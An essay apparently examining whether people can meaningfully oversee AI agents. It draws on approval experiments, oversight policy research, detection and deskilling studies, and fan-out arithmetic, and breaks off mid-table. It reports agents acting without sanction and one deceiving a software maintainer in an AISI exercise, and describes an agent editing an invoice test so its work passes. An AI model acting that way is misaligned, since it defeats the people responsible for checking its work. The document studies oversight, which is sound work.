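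Supporters can reply that people learn nothing from requests they don't read, and that they can spend the time they save reviewing plans and finished work. But they may spend it on other things. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes running three or four sessions at once and checking in when he needs to. At least some of the attention he saves goes to running more agents.

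The exceptions also give a poor picture of the work as a whole. In the refund job, the agent's edit to the invoice test would normally have bypassed the classifier because it changed a project file. Even if the classifier had checked the edit, it would mainly have checked for danger or a lack of permission, and it might well not have been told that the invoices had to match the accounts.

Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent, so the developer has to judge a difficult case in a job she hasn't been following. This is a version of Bainbridge's irony. She may give a rare approval request more attention than the fiftieth in an hour, but it won't include everything that led up to it. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to clarify the task. That seems a poor choice when the task is vague, and Yang and colleagues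 recommend asking the user in such cases.

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agrees that constant approval doesn't work. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results and prefers to limit what agents can reach. An agent with no access to customer records can't leak them, even if a classifier fails to block a harmful action.

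Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. One engineer in Vorwerck's account does this by leaving auto mode and checking each tool call by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he says. The advice is sensible, but it works only if people recognise high-stakes changes. A fixed rule can make Claude Code ask for approval before every release of the shop's software, but the developer will still approve the new rounding function unless she knows that the invoices use it.

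## The case that human judgement cannot be kept

The developer could have judged the new rounding function correctly if someone had told her that the invoices use it. The approaches so far all leave some decisions to a person and rely on getting her the facts she needs to make them. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that this can't work for some military agents, now or in the foreseeable future, because the agent decides which facts are relevant.

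### Initiative and interpretation in targeting

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. One early step is data fusion, which combines drone video, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into a single picture of the battlefield. Davidovic considers a language-model agent doing this work. A commander might tell it that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and ask which one. The agent selects which sensors to consult, finds that three cameras recorded a patch of blue like the hostage's clothing, and names the most likely truck.

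Older systems follow conditions that engineers set in advance. The agent takes over initiative, deciding what to do next and when to ask a person. If it isn't confident enough, it can send another drone instead of going back to the commander. It also takes over interpretation, deciding what the data and the orders mean, such as whether a video of four vehicles fits a patrol's report of a "small convoy". It revises its smaller goals as the situation changes and draws on its memory of earlier events, so it may treat two situations differently even though they look the same to the commander.

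Davidovic's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. International proposals on AI in weapons call for human judgement, for reasons that include safety, responsibility and human dignity. All these reasons require at least that someone's judgement helps to explain the outcome.
2. The main explanation for why a force strikes one target and not another lies in the aims of the operation and the information that identified the target.
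3. When language-model agents do the data fusion, they interpret the aims and select the information.
4. Human judgement then no longer does enough to explain the strike, so this use of agents is incompatible with what the proposals require.

Davidovic compares the person who still decides whether to fire with a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer passed on the evidence against him but left out his alibi. The prosecutor made the decision, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake.

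Davidovic also thinks the judgement of the agent's developers and testers is not enough, because it is too far removed from the outcome once the agent has set its own smaller goals and updated its memory. She argues that the agent processes too much for people to follow as it works, so they would need a second agent to monitor it, and that agent would do some interpreting of its own. She leaves open whether overseeing the second agent would be enough.

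The third premise is a matter of degree. Davidovic recommends building controls that no language model interprets, and people who set such controls keep some of the initiative. Software can enforce such limits, as it did in Luo and Leon-Garcia's prototype. But a limit on which weapons an agent may use doesn't help a commander judge whether the agent has identified the right truck. It is also unclear how far armed forces have adopted such agents, although the US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for them in planning and in the kill chain.

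Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic. She wants governments to test these agents more thoroughly, limit how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome, and stop relying on nominal approval, which she calls "window-dressing". US and Chinese leaders agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the American account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). To meet Davidovic's standard, those humans would have to help determine the target through their own reading of the evidence, not just give the final order.

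### A loan officer who can overrule everything

The same problem could arise in a bank. Suppose it receives 1,000 loan applications a week and requires a loan officer to approve every decision. An agent reads the files and sorts them into 500 clear approvals, 440 clear refusals and 60 doubtful cases. The officer studies a one-page summary of each doubtful case and signs the lists of clear approvals and refusals.

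One of the 440 refusals concerns a self-employed translator whose income halved in the spring because she was in hospital. A letter in her file explains this, but the agent treats the drop as a trend and doesn't mention the letter. The officer can open the file and reverse the refusal, but nothing on the list gives her a reason to. Even if she asked for a summary, she would learn only that the applicant's income had halved, and she would probably refuse the loan too.

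*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The officer has formal authority over all 1,000 applications but almost no real authority over the 440 refusals. The bank would still refuse the translator if another careful officer took over, but the translator might get her loan if the agent interpreted a drop in income differently.

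The bank's rule requires a signature, but a person can approve or reject an agent's output without understanding any of it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to agents, describes much current oversight as "a checkpoint, not a comprehension requirement".

A case study on lending from HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concludes that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. That supports sending doubtful cases to a person, but if only those are sent, the agent has to recognise them, and it classed the translator's ambiguous case as clear. The measures that Mitchell and colleagues propose to support overseers could help the officer think harder about the 60 summaries, but they would do less for an applicant whose file she never opens.

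Links from a summary to the original documents have a similar limit. *JudgmentLens* (2026), which describes a tool for reading court judgments, says such links let readers inspect an AI's interpretation, but doesn't claim they end overreliance. Its evaluation did not systematically show people known errors. In the bank, the officer would find a link to the hospital letter only if the agent had chosen to cite it.

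### Green's critique of oversight policies

Laws and policies often assume that a person in the officer's position can protect the applicant. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that people are generally unable to perform the oversight assigned to them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

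Experiments give the first claim a good deal of support. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which participants judged pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

A later experiment is closer to the loan example. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, working for the European Commission, had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. This is not surprising, because discrimination usually shows up as a pattern across many cases and is rarely visible in a single recommendation. Using the fair AI reduced gender bias, which the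 reviewers had failed to do, but it did not reduce bias by nationality.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader review with more mixed results, a meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, particularly when making decisions. The combination tended to lose accuracy when the AI was better and to gain when it wasn't. This counts against adding a reviewer to improve a system that already outperforms her. But it also means that people were changing the outcomes, sometimes for the worse, so their judgement was not ineffectual in Davidovic's sense.

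Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing" when talk of a human in the loop makes a system sound safer than it is. They point out that some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". A bank that adds an officer to sign everything could therefore try to argue that it owes the translator less than it would without one.

Green wants institutions to take over much of the burden that policies now place on individual reviewers. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for the decision and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

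If the bank followed the first step, it might put files with hospital letters into a trial and count how many its officers rescued. If the result was poor, the bank would need to redesign the process before any real applicant depended on it. This approach suits a fixed algorithm better than an agent that revises its own context, because an agent with a playbook could learn a new lesson about falling incomes the week after its approval. The bank would therefore have to repeat the trial from time to time.

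### Overseers with their own information

Despite this evidence, people may still be able to correct a machine. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score between 1 and 20. A technical fault made some scores wrong, so the researchers could compare the score each worker saw with the one the tool should have displayed.

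The workers often made up for the fault. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose risk it had underestimated, and around 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests the workers were right to be concerned. They investigated the most serious cases about as often even when the score was more than 12 points too low.

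The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The tool marked the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one. They investigated 66% of all marked cases and 57% of those marked in error.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the workers still had the phone calls and the original records, and time to examine them. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study was retrospective, so it can't show how much each condition contributed. But a bank would remove all these conditions if its agent read the files, its officers saw only summaries and its new recruits had never assessed a loan without the agent.

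The better conclusion is that human judgement fails when the overseer depends on the agent for information, or lacks the time or skill to use another source. Davidovic's argument remains strong for data fusion, because nobody can read hundreds of sensor feeds before a strike. It is weaker for lending, where a person can read the whole loan file.

For example, the loan officer could read 60 complete files each week, chosen at random from the 440 refusals. If the agent had overlooked an important letter in 22 of the refusals, she would have about a 96% chance of drawing at least one of those files. She could then tell the agent how to treat temporary drops in income and have it reconsider the other refusals.

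*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) takes a similar position, holding that people can delegate execution, checking and routine decisions as long as they keep authority over purposes and standards. Random sampling gives the officer a basis for using that authority. Setting limits in advance is not enough on its own, because the agent interprets them and she sees only the results it reports. Davidovic could still object that the officer is now judging the agent's performance rather than each applicant. This may be acceptable for loans, because the bank can reopen a refusal, but finding a pattern of mistaken strikes can only protect people who have not yet been hit.

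### Managers and their subordinates

Managers also make decisions based on what their subordinates choose to tell them. If that doesn't make human management pointless, it may seem strange to conclude that relying on an agent ends human judgement. Aghion and Tirole offer a precise account of how managers lose control. In their model, a manager with formal authority expects a payoff of

$$u = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

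Here $B$ is the value of the best project to her, $E$ is the probability that she learns about the projects herself, and $g(E)$ is the cost of learning. The subordinate learns about them with probability $e$, and his favourite project is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average. If she is uninformed, she rationally approves whatever he proposes, because she might choose something worse by herself.

Before costs, each increase in $E$ is worth $B(1-e\alpha)$ times its size. If the subordinate is informed half the time and $\alpha$ is 0.8, the multiplier is $0.6B$. With an agent that is informed 95% of the time and an $\alpha$ of 0.95, it is about $0.1B$. The manager therefore has much less reason to learn about the projects when the agent is capable and its aims are close to hers. She may be better off overall, but she is less able to notice when their aims diverge.

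Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgent decisions also shift real authority to subordinates, and that in a sense even the best-designed organisations are always overloaded. The law accepts some loss of control too. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes an American legal treatise's observation that "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". By this standard, requiring a person to understand everything an AI agent does would be asking more of them than we ask of managers.

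Organisations cope partly because they have other sources of information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies this research to AI advice, cites Dewatripont and Tirole's work on how competition between advocates limits the harm from selective evidence, because the losing side can appeal. Davidovic's prosecutor works in such a system, where a defence lawyer has a strong reason to find the alibi that the police officer left out. The bank could similarly let the translator appeal to someone who reads her whole file. Asking a second agent to argue her case might help less, since two agents built on the same model could overlook the same letter.

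The comparison fails in other ways. A manager can offer a subordinate a promotion or threaten to dismiss him, but neither would work on an AI system. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that such a system departs from its users' aims for technical reasons, not because it has motives, but that governments still need ways to oversee and correct it similar to those they use for people. The paper also warns that delegation becomes hard to reverse once AI has replaced human expertise. A manager who loses confidence in a subordinate can usually do the work herself or hire someone who can. If the bank's officers have read only summaries for ten years, the bank still has the right to take its lending decisions back from the agent, but it may have nobody left who knows how to make them.

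## Do people still catch errors when they supervise agents?

A reviewer can stop reading within an hour, while losing a skill, such as how to assess a loan, might take ten years. Both failures affect whether people can keep control of agents, and researchers have begun to measure them. The simplest measure is how often people refuse when an agent asks them to approve something harmful. Anthropic used this measure in an experiment it published in August 2026, in the announcement that made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

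### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and approved or refused permission requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

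Only 143 testers refused, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused only six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

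In this experiment, people and the classifier hardly made up for each other's mistakes. People caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. If the testers had reviewed every command after the classifier, the number stopped would have risen from 937 to 943.

The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands near the start, when they had seen few requests.

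### What the setting does to the result

Unlike a developer who approves the deletion of her own database, the testers had nothing to lose. Some may have read the command, recognised the danger and approved it anyway because it could hurt nobody. The vendor recorded only approvals and refusals, so it could not tell these testers from those who never read the command. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was meant to be obvious, which should have made them more careful than usual.

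Participants in Anthropic's experiment also had little chance to use the things people usually know better than a classifier does. The refund developer knows that the shop's invoices must match its accounts, and a colleague may remember that a certain folder holds the only copy of something. Independent tests found that permission classifiers often fail when the request doesn't mention such limits. Anthropic's experiment used commands that were visibly dangerous, in projects that didn't belong to any of the participants. These conditions favor the classifier, so the 89% should not be assumed to hold for requests whose danger depends on unwritten knowledge.

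The experiment measures the average catch rate to within about two percentage points, but it shows almost nothing about individuals because each tester saw only one planted command. Everyone might catch one dangerous command in seven, or one person in seven might catch nearly all of them while the rest catch none. The difference matters to an employer, who could choose better reviewers in the second case. Planting several commands per person would help settle this, though a tester who had caught one would probably start looking for the next.

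The decline over a session is less certain than the average. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap, or how many testers saw the command early and how many saw it late. If the timing wasn't random, the late group may have included more people who approve quickly, since they get through more requests.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was justifying a change to it, so its omissions deserve scrutiny. It gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In the company's earlier test on its employees' tool calls, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which suggests that it was far more selective than that, but the earlier test used different commands and an earlier version of the classifier. Anthropic's commercial interest could also have affected its choice of dangerous commands. Still, it is hard to see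 how these problems could have reduced a good human score to 13.6%. The finding that people approve most of the dangerous commands in a long run of routine ones is probably sound, but the exact size of the gap between people and the classifier is much less reliable.

### Requests and plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex, but a high approval rate could come from careless users, a good agent or both. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Real users refuse 30 times as many requests as that reviewer would, presumably because they want a different command or have thought of something else. The experiment is better evidence of reflexive approval than the approval rate is.

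The figure also leaves out requests that users never see because they have turned off the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Users treat plans very differently from single actions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This could mean that people judge plans well and single actions badly, and that oversight should therefore move to plans. That is plausible because plans are written in ordinary language, users see them before they tire of approving things, and the plans concern what users want, which users know better than anyone.

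But plans may simply need more correction, because each contains many decisions. Suppose that users object to any one decision 3% of the time, as they do with permission requests, and reject a plan if they object to anything in it. They would then reject a plan with $n$ decisions with probability

$$1 - 0.97^n$$

This reaches 39% when $n$ is about 16. A plan for a large job could easily contain that many decisions, so users could reject 39% of plans without judging them any better than they judge commands.

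Users don't always reject a plan because they found an error in it. In the trial of Microsoft's Magentic-UI, most participants edited plans to suit their own tastes. Rejecting a plan wastes little work, since the agent hasn't done anything yet, so users may reject a decent one just to add a requirement. Users who reject plans often can still miss the faults that matter, and even a careful reading doesn't help if the agent then departs from the plan.

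Settling the matter would require planting faults in both plans and single requests during the same real jobs, then comparing how many of each people catch. Anthropic's two percentages can't settle it because nobody knows how many of the plans or requests deserved rejection. For now, the case for asking people about plans rests on the arguments above that the user's own knowledge counts most at that stage and that saying no then wastes the least work. Reviewing a plan would have only partly helped the refund developer. She might have seen "change the rounding function" and asked what else used it, but the agent decided to edit the invoice test after its first attempts had failed, when any plan was already out of date.

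### One dangerous request in 1,000

Suppose the online shop's developers receive 400 permission requests a day, or 100,000 in a working year, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. That makes 100 dangerous requests a year. With $N$ requests, a dangerous share $p$ and a detection rate $d$, the expected number of misses is $Np(1-d)$:

| Who checks | Detection rate | Dangerous requests missed per year |
|---|---|---|
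| People, early in a session | 17% | 83 |
| People, on average | 13.6% | 86 |
| People, after 50 or more requests | 5% | 95 |
| Classifier | 89% | 11 |

A fresh reviewer catches 12 more requests out of 100 than a tired one, although the difference looks large as a ratio. Even if a better interface tripled the average human rate, 59 out of 100 would get through. The classifier does much better, but it would still let through 11 dangerous actions a year, or about one a month.

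The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption. Changing it would scale every row equally if detection rates stayed the same, but people's detection rates would probably change, because people are worse at noticing things they rarely see. The testers encountered one dangerous command in a single session, while each of the shop's developers would go days or weeks without encountering one.

### The prevalence effect

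In visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when a target appeared in half of the trials, and 30% when one appeared in 1% of them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which recounts this result, lists later studies that found the same effect with road hazards, baggage and medical images.

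*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. The researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, so that cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the cancers that the service had missed.

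The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the two conditions differed in more than the rarity of cancer. They did worse when they believed that real patients depended on them, so high stakes don't guarantee that people will notice rare dangers. Developers therefore might not do much better on their own projects than in Anthropic's experiment.

People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The shop's one dangerous request in 1,000 (0.1%) would be in the rarer group.

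Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe three possible causes. People may give up searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, or pay less attention to the features a rare target would have. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute these misses mainly to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

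A permission request is easier to inspect than a mammogram, since it may be a single line, but the people who review requests probably share radiologists' habit of stopping the search early. A developer who expects the next command to be harmless may read its first word and approve it. Rarity can hardly explain all of Anthropic's result, because the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands while the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Anthropic didn't vary how common the dangerous commands were, so its data can't separate the effect of rarity from that of fatigue or indifference. The cause matters because a break may restore a tired reviewer but won't make dangerous requests more common.

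An automated classifier could make dangerous requests less rare among those a person reviews. If it caught 89 of the shop's 100 dangerous requests and wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, it would block about 490 requests a year, of which 18% would be dangerous. The prevalence effect gives some reason to expect that a person who reviewed only the blocked requests would catch a larger share of the dangerous ones than if she reviewed the full stream, but she would never see the 11 that the classifier allowed.

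Planted errors can also make targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. The students found more of the rare real targets when the researchers planted extra targets and pointed them out afterwards. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Employers who plant dangerous deletions in an agent's requests might therefore help reviewers spot deletions but do little to help them notice a changed invoice total.

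### Detection without AI in colonoscopy

A reviewer who has stopped paying attention can start again, but attention won't be enough if she has lost the skill to recognise a mistake. The best-known evidence that experts lose skill by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel through a camera and the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a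 fall of six percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

If the AI caused the fall, three months of part-time use were enough to affect doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience. But the patients also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. She also notes that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

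In the study's later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. This adds to the doubt because, unless the AI was useless or harmful, the drop suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, although it could be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

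A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% after. Some doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, the before and after rates were about the same.

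The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. Doctors may look less carefully without the AI while they still use it on other days, then recover their habits once they stop using it. The Norwegian figures are also imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

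Neither colonoscopy study closely resembles supervising an agent. The doctors still steered the camera and watched the screen, where the AI only added marks. A developer who hands over a whole job loses much more practice, though the way she reviews code may preserve some skills. The studies give employers a reason to watch for skill loss, but no estimate of how fast it would happen with agents.

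### Learning to code with an assistant

People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several tasks at once. They randomly gave half of the developers a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks using Trio, then took a quiz without AI. The quiz tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, the skills a person needs to check code written by AI.

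The average score was 50% with AI and 67% without, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen did the research as a fellow. The AI group was not reliably faster. The gap in scores was widest in debugging, the skill the refund developer most needed. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

The way people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot:

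| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The random comparison of people with and without the assistant is much stronger evidence. The people who ran it have ties to a company that sells coding agents, but the result was unwelcome for such a company, so bias in favour of AI is unlikely to explain it.

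Shen and Tamkin had difficulty finding people who would work without AI. In an early pilot, 35% of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and the researchers eventually switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

The study used GPT-4o, now an old model, as a chat assistant rather than an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because people don't even have to think about what to ask. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so the study can't show whether the gap would close after a month of ordinary work with Trio.

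*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several other experiments, which had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised 211 people's scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate results but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

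These studies disagree on whether AI helps or harms learning overall, but they agree fairly well that people who ask for the answer tend to learn less than people who ask why. None of the researchers assigned people to a style of use in these comparisons, so the pattern could partly reflect differences between the people. If the style of use does affect learning, people who supervise agents may learn less, because an agent's main selling point is that it delivers the finished job.

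### What brain activity during essay writing can show

A small 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues, often cited in discussions of AI and skill, used scalp sensors (electroencephalography, or EEG) to record participants' brain activity while they wrote essays. According to Zhou's summary, those who used ChatGPT had the lowest neural engagement. Mitchell and colleagues cite the study as initial evidence that the cognitive cost of using AI "may be measurable", and cite it again in answer to the objection that such costs are overstated.

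Lower EEG activity in people who write essays with a chatbot is weak evidence about how well people supervise agents. They are doing less of the writing, so we would expect less of the brain activity that goes with it. Someone who uses a calculator probably does less mental arithmetic too, but that doesn't tell us whether she would notice a wrong total on an invoice. To learn about oversight from EEG, researchers would have to plant errors in an agent's work, record people while they review it, and test whether the brain measure predicts which errors they miss. Even then, the number of missed errors would be more useful than the EEG result.

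### A reviewer who refused

People sometimes stop an agent. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security exercise in which agents had internet access and some of the models' safety filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project and tried to deceive its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

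The reviewer was in a much better position to catch errors than Anthropic's testers. Someone who maintains a project knows its code, has a stake in keeping it safe and can consider a stranger's proposal without having approved fifty others from the same source in the past hour. The child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania were in a similar position when they corrected a faulty risk score, because they had their own information and experience to compare it with.

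The people running the exercise were in the same position as an agent's usual supervisors, and they found out late. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and contained it within about an hour. Nobody had set up monitoring of the agents as they worked.

A single refusal can't show how often reviewers would catch such a change, and AISI doesn't treat it as reassuring. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. It is now introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

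## Can people keep up with many agents at once?

The maintainer who refused the harmful change could give that one proposal full attention. A developer who runs five agents can't give each one full attention, because while she reads what one has done, the other four are working or waiting for her. Whether she can keep up depends on how long each agent can work alone and how long she takes to understand its work when she returns.

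Most of the large-scale evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported on its customers' use of agents in February 2026 and on its own staff in October. Two smaller studies of developers come from researchers at Microsoft, which also sells coding agents.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, analyzed the company's personnel records, logs of AI use, measures of output, a staff survey, Slack messages, calendars and interviewers' notes on job candidates, and interviewed 17 employees. They found that by August, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Dominguez (2026) reports in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that the ratio in the research teams was 19 to 1.

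*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean, explains how the researchers counted agent hours and employee hours. Agent hours are the time that models, including sub-agents, spend generating text and using tools in sessions an employee started, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. The researchers calculated employee hours by multiplying the number of staff by 40 hours a week.

At six to one, an average employee's agents work 240 hours in a 168-hour week, so more than one is running at any time, on average. But she doesn't necessarily have six agents to supervise. If she starts one session and its agent runs five sub-agents for an hour, the count rises by at least five hours, but she still has only one session to follow. The ratio also assumes a 40-hour work week. If Anthropic's staff work 50 hours, it falls to 4.8.

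The researchers also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write. They counted each token of output as three quarters of a word and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Even non-technical employees would need about half their working week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures for several departments:

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
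|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who spent 40 hours just reading would get through about 9% of her agents' output. She wouldn't need to read all of it. In the refund job, most of the output was commands and edits that no longer mattered by the end, and the part that mattered was one changed number in a test. But the estimate covers only what agents write. She may also have to read a file to check an agent's summary of it, and code takes longer to read than ordinary prose. Engineers at Anthropic must be leaving most of the output unread, but the estimate doesn't show whether they read the right parts.

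The study offers limited reassurance about the quality of agents' code. Engineers deleted or reverted it at a similar rate to code that the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. But people revert code when somebody notices a fault, so if nobody reads the agents' code closely, its faults can survive for longer without raising the rate. The refund agent's change to the invoice test would have counted as good code until somebody compared the invoices with the accounts.

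### Fan-out

Researchers who study people supervising several robots call the number of robots one person can handle fan-out. If each robot can work alone for $N$ minutes before it needs attention, and each intervention takes $I$ minutes, then

$$F = \frac{N}{I} + 1$$

The same formula works for coding agents. If each agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a developer's time, she can handle five agents. While she deals with one, the other four are at different points in their 20 minutes, and the next one needs her just as she finishes.

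This is an upper limit, since several agents may need her at the same time and she will sometimes want a break. The formula also doesn't measure whether each intervention is good enough. If she only glances at each result for five seconds before clicking "approve", she can handle 241 agents by the formula.

Much of a careful intervention goes on recovering awareness. She has to remember what she asked for, find out what the agent has done since and work out what it means, and only then can she decide what should happen next. If $r$ is the time she needs to catch up and $d$ is the time she needs to decide, then

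$$F = \frac{N}{r + d} + 1$$

As models improve, agents can run for longer without help, which raises $N$. But a longer run also leaves her with more to catch up on. The next table assumes that deciding always takes 2 minutes and that catching up on a 20-minute run takes 3:

| Length of run | Fan-out if catching up always takes 3 minutes | Fan-out if catching up takes 15% of the run | Fan-out if catching up takes 3, 8 and 18 minutes |
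|---|---|---|---|
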